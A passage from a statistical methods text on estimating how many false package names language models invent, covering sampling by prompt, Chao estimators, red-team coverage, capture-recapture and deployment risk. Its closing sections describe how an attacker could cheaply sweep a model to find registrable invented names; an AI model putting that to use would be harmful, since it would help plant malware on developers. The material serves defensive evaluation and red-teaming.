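The estimators described so far treat invented mentions as independent draws from one fixed distribution, with one entity per draw. Language models violate all three assumptions because responses to the same prompt resemble each other, a single response can list twenty names, and a provider can replace the model halfway through a study. The resemblance between responses is the most serious problem, but an evaluator can correct for most of it by counting prompts instead of mentions.

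### New prompts and old ones

The evaluator samples a prompt, and the model then samples a response to it. Suppose the model invents a different name for each of 100 prompts and repeats it in all ten responses to that prompt. The sample then has 1,000 mentions of 100 names, each appearing ten times. Because no name appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, and Chao1 estimates a total of exactly 100 names. But a 101st prompt would almost certainly produce a new name, as each of the first 100 did.

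An estimate of zero is right for someone who keeps sending the same 100 prompts. When we set aside one mention, the sample still includes nine other responses to the same prompt. To learn about new prompts, we have to set aside a whole prompt with all ten of its responses. The name in those responses then appears nowhere else in the sample. The same is true of all 100 prompts, so the estimate becomes one new name per prompt.

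Let $T$ be the number of prompts and $Q_1$ the number of names that appear under exactly one prompt, however often they appear there. Then $Q_1/T$ estimates how many new names another prompt would produce if the model answered it as many times as each of the others.

Real data should fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. A hypothetical survey of 2,000 prompts, with three responses each, finds 125 invented names. Sixty of them appear in a single response, 10 in two responses to one prompt, and 20 in all three responses to one prompt. Another 15 appear under two prompts each, and the last 20 appear under four prompts each on average.

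| What the model does next | Calculation | New names per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an old prompt once more | 60 names in one response / 6,000 responses | 10 |
| Answers a new prompt once | (60 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/3 + 20) / 2,000 prompts | 23 |
| Answers a new prompt three times | 90 names under one prompt / 2,000 prompts | 45 |

In the middle row, each name found under only one prompt counts in proportion to how many of that prompt's responses contain it. The usual method, which sets aside one response at a time, gives 10 new names per 1,000 responses, less than half the correct figure for new prompts.

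If the model answers each prompt only once, setting aside a response also sets aside its prompt. The singletons then measure novelty for new prompts, which is usually what a registry needs, but not novelty when the same prompts are run again. A model with a different fixed false name for each prompt and a model that makes up a fresh name on every run would both produce only singletons, but only the second would produce new names if we ran the prompts again. *Forking* (2026), which applies the Good-Turing method to the ways a text can continue after a given context, notes that with one draw per context the ratio of singletons to draws is always one. McCabe and colleagues drew ten answers per question, so their coverage estimates apply to further answers to the same question.

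Churilov ran each model once per prompt, which suits an estimate for new prompts, but pooling his five models gives five responses per prompt. Eleven npm names probably came from one prompt each, and perhaps no other prompt would produce them, yet the pooled counts treat each name as seen five times. For new prompts, the 15% lower limit calculated earlier for the pooled missing mass therefore still holds, but the 30% upper limit does not.

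Repeats also make results look more precise than they are. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem, $\rho$, had a median of 0.744. Treating $R$ runs per problem as independent makes the confidence interval for new problems too narrow by a factor of

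$$\sqrt{1 + (R-1)\rho},$$

which is about 2 for five runs. With ten runs and the same correlation, the factor would be 2.8, and ten responses to one prompt would carry as much information about new prompts as 1.3 responses to different prompts (own calculation). If only the same 99 problems matter, the error goes the other way, and the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be.

These figures come from pass-or-fail results at a low temperature of 0.3, so the correlation for invented names may differ. In the repetition test by Spracklen and colleagues, 43% of the false names came back every time, which suggests that the correlation is substantial. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for unusual uses of plastic bottles and found that differences between one model's answers to the same prompt made up 11% to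 34% of the total variance.

Counting by prompt fails in the same way as counting by mention if the prompts include near-copies. If the 100 prompts in the extreme case were 50 questions in two wordings each, and both wordings produced the same name, every name would appear under two prompts and $Q_1$ would be zero again. Treating all wordings of a question as one prompt avoids this.

A coding agent's long session may have no clear boundaries between prompts, and each answer can depend on earlier ones. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the usual Good-Turing estimate is biased when each item in a sequence depends on the previous one. To avoid this bias, it sets one item aside, drops the items near it, and looks for a match among the rest. Dropping all responses to the same prompt follows the same principle.

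### Several names in one response

Ecologists distinguish abundance data, which count individual animals, from incidence data, which record only whether a species was present in each sampling unit, such as a trap or a plot. Böhme uses both for software testing. In the multinomial model, each test input belongs to exactly one species, such as the path it takes through a program. In the Bernoulli product model, an input can belong to several species, such as the lines of code it runs. Each species has its own probability of appearing in an input, and these probabilities need not add up to one. The Bernoulli product model fits invented names better, because most responses contain none and some contain several.

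Using incidence data also deals with repetition. *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison* (Colwell, Chao and colleagues, 2012) uses a survey of ants in Costa Rica, where ants from one colony turn up together. Counting every ant would mostly measure colony size, so the survey recorded only which species were present in each square metre of forest floor. A name that a model gives in all ten responses to a prompt is much like a colony, so it should count once.

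The minimum estimate for incidence data is Chao2. If $D$ is the number of names seen and $Q_2$ the number that appear in exactly two units, it is

$$D + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

At the lowest of the ant sites, 599 plots contained 227 species, of which 49 appeared in only one plot ($Q_1$) and 23 in exactly two ($Q_2$). Chao2 gives at least 279 species, and $Q_1/T$ implies about one new species for every 12 further plots (own calculations). In the made-up survey of 2,000 prompts, $Q_1$ is 90 and $Q_2$ is 15, so the estimate is 270 unseen names and 395 in total. Counting by response instead would give at most 180 unseen names.

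When $Q_2$ is zero, Chao2 needs the same replacement as Chao1. *Estimating Species Richness* (2011) recommends a corrected form of Chao2 when none of the infrequent species appears in more than one unit. This form gives about 5,000 names for any 100 prompts that each produce one unique name, so in this extreme case the estimate shows only that the list is far from complete.

Chao2 requires the sampling units to be random and independent, but not the individuals within them. The proof uses only the expected values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which are sums over names, so the bound holds on average even if certain names tend to appear together. The usual confidence interval is less robust because it does not account for such clustering, as when one prompt produces five unique names and raises $Q_1$ by five.

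Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, analyse $Q_1/T$ when one observation can have many features. In this setting it estimates an expected number of new features, not a probability, so it can exceed one. They show that if features appear independently of each other, its typical error is at most about $\sqrt{2W/T}$, where $W$ is the average number of features per observation. The made-up survey has 0.1 names per prompt, so the typical error is at most about 10 new names per 1,000 prompts, compared with an estimate of 45. Böhme instead divides $Q_1$ by the total number of appearances to estimate the share of appearances that will be new, which in the survey is 90 out of 200, or 45%.

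For ordinary code, the number of names per response is a minor problem. In Churilov's study, about 5,300 answers contained an invented name, with an average of 1.2 invented mentions each (own calculation). But even a few repeats within an answer can change the estimate, because an answer that installs a package and then imports it mentions the name twice. If 15 of the 45 names seen twice in the worked sample were repeats of this kind, the correct counts would be 195 names in one answer and 30 in two, and the estimated number of unseen names would rise from 360 to 634.

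Direct requests for lists are further from the one-name model. Li and colleagues asked for 20 theorems in each of 30,000 queries and treated the items as up to 600,000 separate draws. The items are not independent, since a model should not list the same theorem twice. If it never does, the number of mentions of a theorem equals the number of lists that contain it, so counting mentions or counting lists gives the same frequency counts and the same forecast of new theorems. The error margins differ, because one unusual list can contribute several rare theorems.

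A larger problem is that all 30,000 queries used the same prompt. The forecast therefore applies only to further repeats of that prompt, and a sample with $T = 1$ gives no basis for predicting what a new prompt would produce.

Clustering also distorts comparisons between studies of different sizes. To compare a large sample with a small one, an evaluator might draw random mentions from the large sample until the sizes match. In the extreme case, where each of 100 prompts produces a different name and mentions it ten times, 100 random mentions out of the 1,000 would contain about 65 different names, but a study that stopped after ten prompts would have only ten names in its 100 mentions. Colwell and colleagues report a milder version of this problem in nature, where species are rarely spread at random. An evaluator should shrink the larger study by removing whole prompts.

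### When the distribution changes

A provider can update a model without changing the name customers use for it. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through the general label `deepseek-chat`, but responses from the same period identified the model as `deepseek-v4-flash`. He could not tell whether the model changed during his run or shortly afterwards.

The effect of such a switch depends on when it happens. Suppose a new model with entirely different false names takes over after 900 of 1,000 invented mentions. Suppose also that each model's missing mass is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of mentions, and would be 18% after 1,000. The pooled estimate is then about 23%, but the new model's own missing mass is 57% because it has supplied only 100 mentions. A late switch therefore makes the estimate too low for the model now in use. After a switch halfway through, the estimate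 would be about right if the two models are similarly inventive, but the count of distinct names would include both models' names and be too high for either one.

Refusals make the sample smaller. The last column below shows the share of each model's remaining answers in Churilov's study that contained an invented name (own calculation).

| Model | Refusals | Invented name, all answers | Invented name, without refusals |
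|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

If users accept a refusal and move on, refusals belong in the sampling frame and cause no bias. But if users rephrase the question until they get code, the sample misses names they would eventually see, so it underestimates both the rate of invented names and how many there are. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered the prompts it refused and invented names at the same rate as on the others, it would have given about 400 more answers with invented names, on top of roughly 860. The true number could be higher or lower, because the refused prompts may not be typical. Churilov tested the model only at its minimal reasoning setting.

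Test prompts can also end up in training data. The prompts that Spracklen and colleagues wrote or collected have been public since January 2025, along with lists of the packages that exist. Churilov expects this to bias his rates downward, since a model may do better on questions it has already seen. Estimates of how many names fresh prompts would produce would then be too low as well. He had no new prompts for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rates were lower on Stack Overflow questions, which have long been public with their answers. This fits his explanation, but those questions differ from the artificial tasks in many other ways.

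Zhou and colleagues warn that repeated runs would also be dependent if the provider cached answers. If a provider returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt, a false name looks more stable than it is, and further repeats seem less likely to produce new names than they are.

### A sampling design

An evaluator should first state which population of prompts the result is meant to describe, such as the Python questions that developers sent to a company's coding assistant in October. Sampling at random from the assistant's log weights questions by how often developers asked them. Questions from a public site are a reasonable substitute, but the result then describes the questions on that site.

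The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *Refusing the Impossible* gave 17 models requests they could not properly fulfil, and found that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model 15%. The models produced baseless code for 64% of the requests phrased as work on internal documentation and for 43% of those phrased as coming from a learner.

Prompts written after the model's training ended are the best protection against contamination. Zhou and colleagues chose the 100 newest problems available for this reason, though they note that new problems could still be contaminated.

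They also give a formula for how many times to run each prompt:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance within prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of a response}}}.$$

On their data, repeats improved precision only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Prompts from a log cost almost nothing, and package names need no answer key, so the most precise approach is to collect one response to each of many prompts. The formula concerns average scores, but the same reasoning should apply to $Q_1/T$. A few repeats are still needed to tell stable names from one-off names. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs estimated the correlation between runs almost as well as five.

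A sensible pilot would use about 2,000 prompts with three responses each. At the average cost in Churilov's study, the 6,000 responses would cost about $35 (own calculation). Each response should start a new conversation, with caching switched off where possible. The evaluator should send the requests in random order and record the time and model identifier returned with each response. Zhou and colleagues could not check for drift because they did not know the processing order of their batch jobs. Rerunning a few hundred of the prompts at the end would allow this check. If names from the original responses recur less often in the rerun than they did between runs made close together, the model has probably changed.

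The evaluator then records how many prompts and how many responses each invented name appeared in. Publishing $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and the next few counts, plus the number of names that appeared in only one response, would let others estimate novelty for both new and old prompts. The evaluator also needs to count refusals separately.

Error margins should come from resampling whole prompts with all their responses. The standard method, the bootstrap, draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. It works for rates but fails for anything based on singletons, because drawing a prompt twice makes its singletons appear twice. Resampling the worked sample mention by mention would leave about 83 singletons on average instead of 180, and a missing mass of 8% instead of 18%.

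Leaving prompts out avoids the duplicates. The evaluator divides the prompts at random into 20 groups and recalculates the estimate without each group in turn. If the results are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{20}$ with mean $\bar\theta$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{19}{20}\sum_k(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^2}.$$

Leaving out one mention at a time from the worked sample gives an estimated error of 1.6 percentage points for the missing mass, close to the 1.5 points from the formula for independent mentions. For Chao1, the same method gives a more cautious error of 147 names, compared with 78 from the formula. In the hypothetical survey, the 95% interval for the 45 new names per 1,000 prompts is about 34 to 56 if no prompt has more than one of the rare names.

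Intervals from resampling prompts account only for new prompts from the same sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when the data come from only a few clusters, and that many benchmarks draw on two to ten sources. Both large studies of package names used only two sources, Stack Overflow and Llama 2, and resampling their prompts cannot show what a third source would add.

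The pilot also helps to plan the main study. Chao and Colwell give a formula for the number of further sampling units needed to find a share $x$ of the unseen names that Chao2 estimates, if those names are equally common:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1-x)}{\ln\left(1-\dfrac{2Q_2}{(T-1)Q_1+2Q_2}\right)}.$$

The made-up survey has found 125 of at least 395 names. To reach 80% of that minimum, or 316 names, it would have to find 71% of the 270 unseen names. That would take about 7,400 more prompts, which would cost about $130 with three responses to each prompt at the same price per response.

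## How much of the space red-teaming covers

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a model's failures. Suppose a red team collected the worked sample and so has a list of 300 false names. By the Good-Turing estimate, those names account for about 82% of future invented mentions. But the Chao1 estimate of the total is at least 660 names, so the list contains at most about 45% of them. If the team reported that it had found 82% of the false names, it would be confusing coverage by probability with coverage by count.

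The 82% is an estimate that could be off by a few points in either direction. The 45% is only an upper bound, because the same frequency counts also fit an endless tail of rare names, which would make the coverage by count zero. Unless the team can rule out a long tail of very rare names, it can't claim to have found even 1% of the false names the model can invent.

### How much more searching would reach 95%?

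Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a formula for the missing mass after $m$ further draws:

$$M_m = M_0\left(1 - \frac{f_1}{f_1 + nu}\right)^{m+1}$$

Here $M_0$ is the current estimate, $f_1/n$, and $u$ is the estimated number of unseen names, about 360 in the worked sample. Each further invented mention multiplies the missing mass by about 0.9995, so reducing it from 18% to 5% would take roughly 2,560 more invented mentions. If one package mention in 20 is invented, the team would need about 51,000 more package mentions. The list would then contain about 560 of the 660 names, or 85% (own calculations).

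This forecast is fragile because it assumes that all 360 unseen names are equally common. The table compares it with two other models of the tail that also fit the worked sample (own calculations).

| Assumption about the tail | Further invented mentions needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 360 equally common unseen names | 2,560 |
| Two groups of names, 836 in total | 3,840 |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.6 | 23,600 |

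If the power law is right, a team that stops after 2,560 more mentions will have reached 89%. Ecologists usually avoid forecasting beyond a doubling of the sample, and this forecast goes well past that. It is useful for drawing up a budget, but the team should recalculate f1/n as the mentions come in and stop on the basis of the new figure. (Stopping the first time the estimate dips below 5% makes the result slightly optimistic, so it is worth collecting a few hundred more mentions to confirm it.)

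### Whose invented mentions?

The 82% applies to further answers to the same kinds of prompts, and a red team's prompts are rarely those of its users. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 invented mentions came from questions about data analysis and 100 from questions about web development, with 117 singletons in the larger group and 63 in the smaller. The estimated coverage is then 87% for data analysis but only 37% for web development. If users' invented mentions are split the other way, with nine in ten from web development, the list covers

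$$0.1 \times 87\% + 0.9 \times 37\% = 42\%$$

of them. Nothing about the model or the list has changed.

A team that knows both mixes can correct for the difference in this way, but the answer then depends mostly on 100 of its 1,000 mentions. The team can't correct for topics it never tried. Böhme compares narrow regions of a program's possible inputs to remote islands with their own species. A team that asks only about Python will never find the false Ember package names that all five of Churilov's models produced.

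Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, make the same point about ordinary software bugs. Ten bugs behind an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one bug on the sign-in screen. They therefore define the missing mass as the probability that a user of the released software meets a bug that testing did not reveal. They still use the Good-Turing estimate, but every bug report has to come from a real user, because automated tests can only show how often the testing program runs into a bug.

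For invented names, a random sample of users' logged sessions would work. A list of reported names with the duplicates removed would not work, because every name would appear exactly once and the estimated missing mass would always be 100%.

The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call a conservative upper bound is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%, but the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in 53% of samples. With 50 reports, it did so in 57%. At these sizes, a manager who relied on the estimate would underestimate the risk more than 40% of the time.

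The average excess is negligible in larger samples, so a team that wants an upper limit has to add a margin for chance. For the worked sample, a one-sided 95% limit is about 20.5% instead of 18%, if the errors roughly follow a bell curve (own calculation).

Fixing one bug can expose others that nobody could reach before, and blocking a false name might similarly expose other false names. A coding agent that can't install one invented package may try another, and a sample collected without the blocklist doesn't show what the agent would try next. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat each estimate as describing the software only in its current state. A red team should therefore collect a new sample once the blocklist is in place.

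Nobody seems to have published an estimate of invented package names weighted by real use. Churilov found that models invented names more often for tasks written by Llama 2 than for curated Stack Overflow questions, and concluded that rates measured on curated questions are lower bounds for what users will see. That follows only if users' questions resemble the Llama 2 tasks more than the curated questions, which nobody has shown.

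### Searches that learn from their finds

When a prompt produces a false name, a good red team tries similar prompts instead of asking random questions. This finds failures faster, but it breaks the assumption that every mention comes from the same distribution.

Software testers have studied this problem for years. A fuzzer tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. The fuzzer AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small changes to it, so the probability of reaching a given part of the program changes during the search. To test the ecological estimators under these conditions, Böhme ran a modified AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run, or 8.2 months in total. Each different path that an input could take through a program counted as a "species".

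After one minute, the Chao1 estimate of the number of paths was about seven times the reference value for one program and about a tenth of it for another. The average error fell to within 10% after 12 hours for four of the programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But the reference value was the estimate from the same run at 100 hours, so the error had to reach zero by then even if that estimate was wrong.

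The published path counts allow a stricter test. The table compares the estimated coverage after six hours with the paths found by then as a share of those found in the full run, which lasted 800 hours for libxml2 and 100 hours for the others. Since more paths may remain, true coverage at six hours can't be higher than the share in the last column (own calculation from averages over the runs).

| Program | Estimated coverage after 6 hours | Highest possible coverage after 6 hours |
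|---|---|---|
| json | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| wireshark | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| libjpeg-turbo | 95.2% | 84.8% |
| openssl | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| ffmpeg | 71.8% | 94.2% |
| libxml2 | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The coverage estimate was too high for five of the six programs. Some excess is normal because Chao1 gives a minimum total, which makes the coverage estimate a maximum. The fuzzer's learning adds to the excess. In some runs on libjpeg-turbo, discoveries seemed to have almost stopped, and then the fuzzer suddenly found hundreds of new paths. Böhme explains that this can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a value that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it. A red team could see a similar jump in discoveries if it found a new topic or way of phrasing requests.

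Short forecasts did better: from 18 hours onwards, predictions of the number of paths up to four hours ahead were within 2% on average. Böhme found little support for the rule against forecasting beyond a doubling of the sample, but these forecasts were too short to test it, since adding four hours to 18 increases the sample by less than a quarter. Only the forecasts from the first few hours could test the rule, and some of those were off by as much as 50%.

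*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later reported less encouraging results for searches that learn. The usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the probability that the next input will find something new, because a fuzzer that learns becomes more likely to find a given error over time. An engineer who trusts these estimators might stop when reaching the permitted risk would actually take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper also proposes estimators that account for the learning.

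The usual estimate can also be too high when a single run finds many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which one rare run reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. After 100 runs there are 1,021 singletons, and dividing by 100 predicts about ten new pieces in every further run. But only three of the 100 runs contain a singleton, so the chance that the next run finds anything new is about 3%. In tests on real programs, counting the runs that contain a singleton, rather than the singletons themselves, cut the median error to a fifth.

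The same correction helps with invented names. In the hypothetical survey of 2,000 prompts, 90 names appeared under only one prompt. If those 90 names came from 60 prompts, the list should still grow by about 4.5 names per 100 new prompts, but the estimated chance that a new prompt will produce at least one unlisted name is 60/2,000, or 3%.

Another proposal is to wait until learning no longer matters. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test a rule that this point comes when the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. If all items are equally common, there are then at least as many items seen once as unseen. Invented names may never reach that point, because with a power-law tail, names seen once outnumber names seen twice by more than two to one on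 average, however large the sample (own calculation). In the worked sample the ratio is four to one.

### Automated searches for invented packages

At least two programs search for false package names. HFuzzer, by Zhao and colleagues, generates coding tasks to test whether models invent Python packages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports that HFuzzer found more distinct false names than an earlier tool, GPTFuzzer-A, and that its tasks were more varied. This shows which tool searches better, but not how many names either one missed. If one tool finds 50 names and another finds 20, there could still be ten more names or ten million.

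Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, use a search to retrain the model. They start with 20 coding prompts and repeatedly sample the model's answers. The training makes real package names more likely and false ones less likely. When a prompt stops producing false names, or after five rounds of training, the model rewrites it in different words that should still call for the same packages. Each rewrite starts from the original prompt, so the wording doesn't drift further from it each time.

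On new versions of the prompts, the share of invented packages was 3.9% after training with six rounds of rewording, compared with 12.7% after training on the original wording alone. The model had evidently learned to avoid false names in response to particular wordings of a task, but still invented them in response to others. A red team that tries each task in one wording will therefore probably miss false names that other wordings would produce.

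The full method reduced the invented share from 21.2% to 2.6% in one DeepSeek model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in another. But all 40 test prompts were reworded versions of the same 20 tasks, so the results don't show how much the training helps with other tasks. The researchers had also chosen those 20 because the original model answered them with at least one false name. Frequency counts from such a search could not be used to estimate coverage for ordinary users, because they would come from prompts known to produce false names and from a model that kept changing.

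### Comparing two teams' lists

If one team's frequency counts can't be trusted, it may seem better to compare the lists of two teams. Suppose team A has found 400 names and team B has found 300, of which 120 are also on A's list. If B's names are a fair sample of all names, A has found about 40% of the total, which must then be about 1,000. In general, for lists of length $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $m$ names in common,

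$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Ecologists call this capture-recapture because they use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch first and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Churilov's data can be used to test the estimate, with models in place of teams. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini produced 1,005 different false names between them, of which 344 were on both lists, so the lengths of the two lists add up to 1,349. The estimate is highest if the lists are equally long, so it can't exceed $674.5^2/344$, or 1,323 names (own calculation). That would leave at most 318 names that neither model had produced. But the other three models produced 1,277 names that were on neither list, bringing the total for all five to 2,282.

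The estimate also depends on which two models are compared. The lists from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlapped much less. If Gemini's list had been as long as Haiku's, which had 605 names, the estimated total would be about 2,050 (own calculation).

Shared prompts are probably a large part of the problem. Suppose a model can invent 10,000 names, each tied to a different prompt, and gives the false name in 70% of its answers to that prompt. Two teams that use the same 1,000 prompts will each find about 700 names and have about 490 in common, so they will estimate a total of 1,000, which is only the number of names those prompts can produce. If each team picks 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts at random, they will have about 49 names in common and the estimate will be about 10,000, the correct total.

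Even with separate prompts, the estimate can be far too low because some names are much more common than others. Suppose a model has 100 common names, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 10,000 rare ones, each with a 1% chance. Two teams will each find about 190 names. Their lists will have about 82 in common, nearly all of them common names, and the estimated total will be 440 instead of 10,100.

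Models that learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials will also overlap more than chance would predict, which lowers the estimate further. DeepSeek and GPT can't reveal names that only Claude or Gemini would invent, so the 1,323 could at best be a total for DeepSeek and GPT. Names that only one of the two can invent reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. If two teams divide the topics between them to avoid duplicate work, the estimate will also be far too high, because their lists will have hardly anything in common.

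The calculation does not show when this happens. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture with three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. When each action had the same chance of going missing, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number, as they should. Theodoro then simulated a fifth more loss for the actions that one of the logs could not show. Only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, although they were barely wider than before.

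The overlap between two lists is more useful than the total when one of them comes from a random sample of users' prompts. A red team can search however it likes, learning from its finds, and then check its finished list against such a sample. If 150 of 200 invented mentions in the sample have names on the list, the list covers about 75% of users' invented mentions, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81% if the mentions are independent. At the rate in Churilov's study, collecting 200 invented mentions would take about 6,300 answers and cost about $37 (own calculations). This check requires no assumptions about the tail or how the team searched.

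### From a test to deployment

High coverage can still leave many failures when a model has many users. If a service gave a million programming answers a day and invented names at the rate Churilov found, it would produce about 32,000 invented mentions daily. A list with 82% coverage would miss about 5,700 of these, and one with 95% coverage would miss about 1,600 (own calculations).

Jones and colleagues approach deployment from a different angle. They choose a particular behaviour and forecast how likely the riskiest prompt is to trigger it. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. Most of these probabilities may be close to zero, but more users mean more prompts, and the highest probability among them rises. The method converts the probabilities to scores, takes the ten highest scores from the test, and fits a straight line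 to them. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $p_{\max}(n)$ is roughly the highest probability among $n$ prompts, and $C$ and $\beta$ come from the fitted line.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain false name, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula predicts that the riskiest of a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of producing it, and the riskiest of a billion about 3%. If $\beta$ is 0.15 instead, the figure for a billion prompts is 18% (own calculations). Only ten prompts determine the slope, so Jones and colleagues caution that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

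This method can't count names that nobody has seen, because the evaluator has to specify the behaviour in advance. It would suit a watchlist of dangerous names, such as the 23 or more former malware names that Churilov's models suggested. It would add little for invention in general, because some prompts produce a false name every time, so even a small test would find a highest probability close to 100%.

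### What partial coverage is worth

Even with low coverage, an attacker whose prompts resemble those of the victims can spend a few dollars and find most of the names that come up often. Churilov's sweep of five models cost about $1,160, more than half of it for the two Claude models. The 40,000 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 cost $11.11 and contained 1,251 invented mentions, at less than a cent each. In 40,000 answers, a name that appears in one answer in 10,000 has a 98% chance of turning up at least once, and a name that appears in one answer in 100,000 has a 33% chance (own calculations).

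A defender can run the same sweep for the same price and reserve the common names first, which leaves an attacker with less valuable ones. In the service with a million answers a day, the most common name in the worked sample would appear about 2,400 times daily. If the 360 unseen names are all equally common, each would appear about 16 times a day (own calculations). That may still be enough for a patient attacker, who can register many of them for free.

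An attacker can use only some of the false names that models invent. In April 2026 Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket an earlier list of 127 names that all five models had invented. They reviewed the list and found that an outsider could register 53 of the names. Of the rest, PyPI already prohibited some, and others were too similar to existing names or belonged to namespaces with owners. A defender should therefore measure coverage of the names that an attacker could use. Churilov has since corrected the list to 104 names, but nobody has published a new count of those open to registration.

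The day after sending the list, Churilov accidentally published it in his public code repository, where it stayed for six months. He later used the mistake to test whether publishing names makes attackers more likely to register them. By November, somebody had registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%).

Names that all five models invent may be more attractive to register anyway, so the main comparison was with names that exactly four models had invented, matched by frequency and length. In this comparison, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered. The 95% interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points.

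The experiment's result is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%. Few people may have noticed the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads. A list that security news sites reported on might attract much more attention.

It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. At least one was, since npm removed the package as malware. Two others were empty, and the owner of one had left a note that they were reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22 and draws no conclusion about their owners' intentions. Models tend to invent plausible names, so some owners may be ordinary developers who chose an obvious name for a new package. Tracking a set of equally plausible names that no model had invented would show how many registrations to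 expect by chance.

A defender who blocks everything outside an approved list doesn't need to know the false names. Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor can do this with either a copy of the registry or a curated list of packages. A curated list also stops false names that somebody has since registered, but it blocks every real package that nobody has approved yet.
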